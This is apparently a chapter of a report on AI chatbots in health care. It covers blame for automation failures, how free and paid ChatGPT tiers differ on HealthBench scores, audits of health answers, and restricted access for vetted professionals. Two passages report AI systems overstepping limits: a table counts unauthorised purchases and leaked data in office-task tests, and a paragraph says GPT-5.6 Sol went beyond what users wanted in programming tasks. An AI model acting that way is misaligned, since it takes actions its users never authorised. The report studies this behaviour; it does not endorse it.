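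The term also fits a 2018 case in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The driver was partly at fault, but people are bad at watching a system that rarely needs intervention, and Uber had chosen to rely on a person to do that.

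Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the nearest human, but they are a handful of famous accidents and cannot show how often this happens. The mock-juror experiments cannot show this either, because participants judged only the doctor. Half of them sided against a radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI, only slightly fewer than when no AI was involved. Agreeing with the AI therefore gave the radiologist little protection unless jurors also heard the AI's error rate.

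A better test would let jurors divide the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the company that made the AI, and vary how much time the radiologist had to check each scan. If jurors blamed a radiologist with ten seconds per scan as much as one with ten minutes, that would support Elish's argument. It would also give hospitals a reason to worry about Green's objection that an organisation can use human oversight to deflect blame from its own choice of system onto the person who signs off the decision.

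## What free, paid and restricted access change

The advantage of paying for ChatGPT can change within weeks. On OpenAI's main test of difficult health tasks, the gap between the free and paid models widened in July 2026 and narrowed again in August. Companies also reserve some abilities for particular professionals, and other users can't get them by paying more.

### What differs between versions of ChatGPT

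ChatGPT's consumer plans are Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Go costs $8, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three versions of Pro, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and only the $500 plan includes the "Ultrafast" versions of the company's leading models.

The information on models in the next table comes from Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*, the reasoning controls and limits from OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and the rules on medical records from OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The last row is based on OpenAI's announcement of the Go plan.

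| | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model in ordinary chats, October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Extra reasoning | A "Think" button | A slider |
| Files, images and other tools | Lower limits | Higher limits |
| Connecting medical records (US adults) | Yes | Yes |
| Connected records used for training or ads | No | No |
| Advertising | Tests in the US | None |

Reasoning is text that a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. More reasoning takes longer and costs more, but it does not change which model the person is using. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.6 was current, a Go subscriber who pressed Think got more reasoning from Luna, the lighter model, but did not get access to Sol.

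Usage limits can affect a medical conversation even when the model stays the same. OpenAI limited how many text messages free users could send until it removed the limit in August 2026. A chatbot that interviews a patient before giving advice, as Hua and colleagues recommend, needs several exchanges, so a person near the limit might have run out of messages before getting the advice. In June, OpenAI offered Plus subscribers more memory, which lets the model draw on more of what they have told it before.

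The rules on data and advertising differ less between levels of access for health than for other subjects. The user's settings determine whether OpenAI may train models on chats that don't use connected records. OpenAI has said it will not show advertisements in conversations about health, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*.

### How the health gap changed in 2026

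In May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for everyone. NDTV's *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT A Smarter, Sharper Default Model, Free for Everyone* reported that a separate model, GPT-5.5, remained available only to paying customers. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the free model performed about as well as the company's frontier "Thinking" models on a combination of health tests.

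Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users, and later in July it called Sol its strongest model yet for health. Free users kept GPT-5.5 Instant in ordinary chats until August, when GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it. Both groups moved to GPT-6 models in October.

All of these releases have scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of difficult tasks that clinicians might bring to a chatbot. OpenAI scores each answer from 0 to 100 against criteria that physicians wrote, then adjusts the score for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. An answer of 2,000 characters needs no adjustment, and every additional 500 characters lower the score by 1.47 points. The August version of Sol scored 56.6 before the adjustment. Its answers averaged 2,894 characters, so the adjustment subtracted about 2.6 points, reducing the score to 54.0.

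The table combines scores from three OpenAI system cards, which report tests of new models: *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, updated in September).

| Models compared | Lighter or free model | Paid model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 | 38.4 | 51.8 | 13.4 |
| July: GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.4 | 60.5 | 22.1 |
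| August: GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, chat versions | 44.1 | 54.0 | 9.9 |
| September: GPT-6 Luna and Sol, before the chat release | 60.8 | 60.8 | 0 |

The June gap is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement that the two kinds of model were comparable. The announcement covered a combination of tests, so a strong result on another test could have offset a weak one here. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and the August card does not specify which version scored 38.4. Since the June and July rows each combine two cards, their gaps are less certain than the other two.

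Free and paid users may now get health answers of different quality, despite the equal scores in September. OpenAI tuned the October models for everyday conversation, and its previous chat models had scored lower than the versions it released for other work. Sol fell from 60.5 in July to 54.0 in its August chat version, while Luna fell from 55.7 to 44.1, which widened the gap between them from 4.8 points to 9.9. OpenAI did not state in the August card which reasoning setting it used for HealthBench, so different settings could explain some of that change.

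The size of the gap also depends on the test. On the original HealthBench, which covers health conversations more generally, the August chat versions were only 1.7 points apart (53.3 for Luna and 55.0 for Sol), and on HealthBench Consensus they were 0.7 points apart. The gap was largest on the test designed around clinicians' tasks, which are probably the least similar to a layperson's questions.

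OpenAI also compared factual errors on demanding medical, legal and financial questions. Replies with at least one error were 62% less common with Luna, the new free model, than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the old one, and 68% less common with Sol, the paid model. Replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with Luna therefore reduced these errors for free users far more than moving from Luna to Sol would have.

### The 88.0 and 53.2 figures

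The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay* reported a much larger difference in July. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 Instant and physicians' answers in every category, with the largest gaps in completeness (88.0% versus 53.2%) and helpfulness for health decisions (83.0% versus 50.8%). It did not specify whether the lower figures belonged to the physicians or to one of the older models.

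The 53.2% figure is probably not the free model's score. The article attributed the figures to HealthBench Professional, on which Sol scored 60.5 overall, but the categories match a different comparison that OpenAI described in June. In it, a panel of physicians judged 3,500 answers for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians' answers and older models on every criterion. If the July ratings followed the same pattern, the lowest scores belonged to the physicians or GPT-4o.

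The Decoder suggested that doctors might score lower because of time pressure or missing tools. Time pressure is unlikely to explain the June result, because OpenAI gave the physicians unlimited time and internet access, though no AI. They could not examine patients, but an examination, though important in a clinic, would not help anyone answer a written question.

### Why the gap keeps moving

A company usually updates its free and paid versions on different days. The most capable new model tends to be expensive to run, so paying customers get it first. The gap narrows when the company makes a cheaper model of the same generation the free default, then widens again with the next paid release. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its free and paid versions were nearly equal. Twenty-one days later it released GPT-5.6, and free users got their version of it 28 days after that.

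The default model for free users can change before a study of it is published. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) collected answers on 5 March and published the results on 8 July, and the free default changed twice between those dates.

### Two audits of health answers

Scherr used OpenAI's API to generate 1,320 short health conversations on 11 subjects, such as diabetes and mental health. The audit compared GPT-4o, which Scherr treated as the older free model, with GPT-5.2-chat, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, and GPT-5.2-thinking, which required payment. Half the questions mentioned something a social media influencer had done.

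| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 227 | 305 | 423 |
| Average reading ease | 26.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 |

Higher reading-ease scores mean simpler text, and American guidelines for patient materials correspond to scores of roughly 60 to 80. The averages are well below that range. Scherr concludes that none of the 1,320 answers reached the recommended level, but the highest score was 70.21, which is within the range.

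The large difference in readability was between GPT-4o and the two newer GPT-5.2 models, so it reflects the models' age more than their price. Free users had been getting GPT-5.2 Instant by default since December, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The paid GPT-5.2 model gave longer answers than the free one, but they were no easier to read.

Scherr also found, on weak evidence, that the paid model's answers were "colder" and more biased. The tone software scores positive and negative words, so an answer that warns about pain or danger can score as cold even if it is considerate. Another program rated each answer for six kinds of bias, including religious bias and a bias in length. The six ratings rose and fell almost together, which suggests that the program was not detecting six separate problems. The choice of model explained only about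 3% to 4% of the variation in these ratings, and Scherr cautions that they do not confirm actual bias.

Mentioning an influencer made answers slightly harder to read, by about 4 points, with no detectable difference between models. The audit did not measure whether any answer was medically correct, so it cannot show which tier gives better advice.

An audit in *BMJ Open* assessed the accuracy of chatbot answers, but not how paying for access affects it. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers put 50 questions to each of five publicly available chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek) in February 2025. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and another 20% highly problematic.

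The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The question format also mattered, as open-ended questions, which often asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots refused to answer only twice. These results show what anyone could get from a chatbot in early 2025 by asking a leading question, and all five companies have released newer models since.

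### A higher price does not always buy safer behaviour

Tests outside health show that a more expensive model can be more capable without being more careful. OpenAI gave its models office tasks involving email, web browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. It counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data.

| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With it |
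|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions, given to users by default, on when the model must ask the user for approval. Terra, the mid-priced model in its family, did better than Sol, the flagship. For all three GPT-5.6 models, the policy made more difference than the choice of model. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work.

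### Safety tests at low effort, capability tests at high effort

OpenAI says in its August card that it tests safety, including responses to mental health problems, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, and capabilities at the highest. The low setting represents most actual use, while the high one gives an upper bound on what the model can do.

A company testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon should use the model's most capable setting, because a determined attacker would use it too. To learn how the model responds to a distressed person, the company should test the quick replies that most people receive.

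The safety scores therefore apply best to free users who never press Think and to paying users who leave the slider low, because they don't cover higher reasoning settings. More reasoning may make a model safer, but that isn't guaranteed. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, and suspected that the model's persistence at the highest reasoning settings was partly responsible. A test at the lowest setting could miss such a problem.

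The capability scores show what a paying user might get with the slider at its maximum, and they overstate what a free user gets from a quick reply.

At the lowest setting, the August models differed more from their predecessor than from each other. A score of 1 means every reply met OpenAI's rules.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long simulated conversations about self-harm | 0.967 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
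| Eating disorders, users under 18 | 0.635 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, users under 18 | 0.725 | 0.857 | 0.865 |

In the self-harm test, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 8.9% with Luna and 9.9% with Sol. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the models with real users and planned to investigate the discrepancy. On the tests for younger users, both new models scored higher. Paying for Sol made little difference to any of these results.

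### From a test score to a user's decision

HealthBench Professional measures how fully an answer meets physicians' criteria, so a 9.9-point gap does not mean that 9.9% more paying users make the right decision. The British headache trial showed how much can go wrong between a good answer and a good decision.

Comparing the health of free and paying ChatGPT users would not show whether the paid version leads to better medical decisions. People who pay probably have more money on average, and may have better access to doctors. They may also use ChatGPT more often and for different problems. A fair test would randomly assign people to the free or paid version, give both groups the same medical problems, and compare what they decided to do.

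Such a trial would have to be large. In the British trial, about 43% of people chose the right service. If a better model raised that to 48%, researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To detect a rise of 2 percentage points, they would need more than 9,000 in each group. They would also have to keep both models fixed throughout, which is difficult when a company replaces them every few months.

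### Restricted access for professionals

Access sometimes depends on who the user is. OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 available to the public but reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities for "trusted defenders", people who work to protect others from attacks. Other users whose requests trigger the safeguards can retry them on a less capable model, while trusted defenders can get help from GPT-5.6 itself.

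Such a scheme exists because a message often does not reveal its sender's purpose. A security engineer checking an employer's systems and a criminal planning to break into them may ask nearly the same question. Information about the sender can distinguish the two.

Who has access to a model can change the right response to a request. Under the earlier rule for acting on a warning, if helping an attacker is 999 times as harmful as refusing a legitimate user, refusing is better when the chance that a request is malicious is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose 1 in 500 requests of some kind from the public is malicious, but only 1 in 10,000 from people the company has vetted. The company should then refuse the public and help the vetted users, even though the request and the model are the same.

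The same reasoning can justify stricter treatment. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A company can also restrict an entire release. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It opened the model to the public 13 days later.

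Vetting also produces errors. An independent researcher, or a technician at a small hospital, may do the same defensive work as someone at a large company but find it harder to prove. If so, the organisations with the fewest security staff would get the weaker tool. Criminals may also steal or buy a trusted account, which would make requests from vetted users riskier than the provider assumed.

### Who should get the stronger model

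The main argument for tiers is cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-6 Sol and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. Sending each of them one 600-token reply would cost $1.8 million a week at Sol's price and $9 million at Astra's. These are prices rather than OpenAI's own costs, and real conversations are longer, but the figures show why a company might not give everyone its most expensive model. Subscriptions can also help pay for the free version.

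Whether the extra $7.2 million would be worth spending depends on how many serious mistakes it prevented. If Astra prevented one per million replies, it would prevent 300 a week, at $24,000 each. Many health systems would pay that to save a life, but not to spare someone an unnecessary appointment. Benchmark scores can't show how many serious mistakes Astra would prevent, because that depends on what people do with the answers.

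The objection to tiers is that the people who most need good advice may be the least able to pay for it. Scherr argues that free users are more likely to have low incomes, be older or have limited digital skills. They may also have no doctor to ask and be less likely to notice a mistake.

Free access still gives these people something they might not otherwise have, and the free model improved quickly in 2026. But a chatbot is not necessarily better than none, since participants in the British trial did no better with one than with their usual sources. Studies therefore need to test whether the free version helps, as well as measure the gap between the versions.

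A company could also assign its stronger model based on how serious the question is. Until December 2025, ChatGPT automatically moved some free users' difficult or sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI then ended automatic switching on the Free and Go plans, saying that it wanted to give users more control and that GPT-5.2 Instant had become good enough to handle sensitive conversations.

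Free users now have to decide when to press Think. The student with the sudden headache might not press it, because he does not know that the suddenness makes his question serious. Automatic switching would make that decision for him, but it could also fail if he did not know to mention that the headache was sudden.
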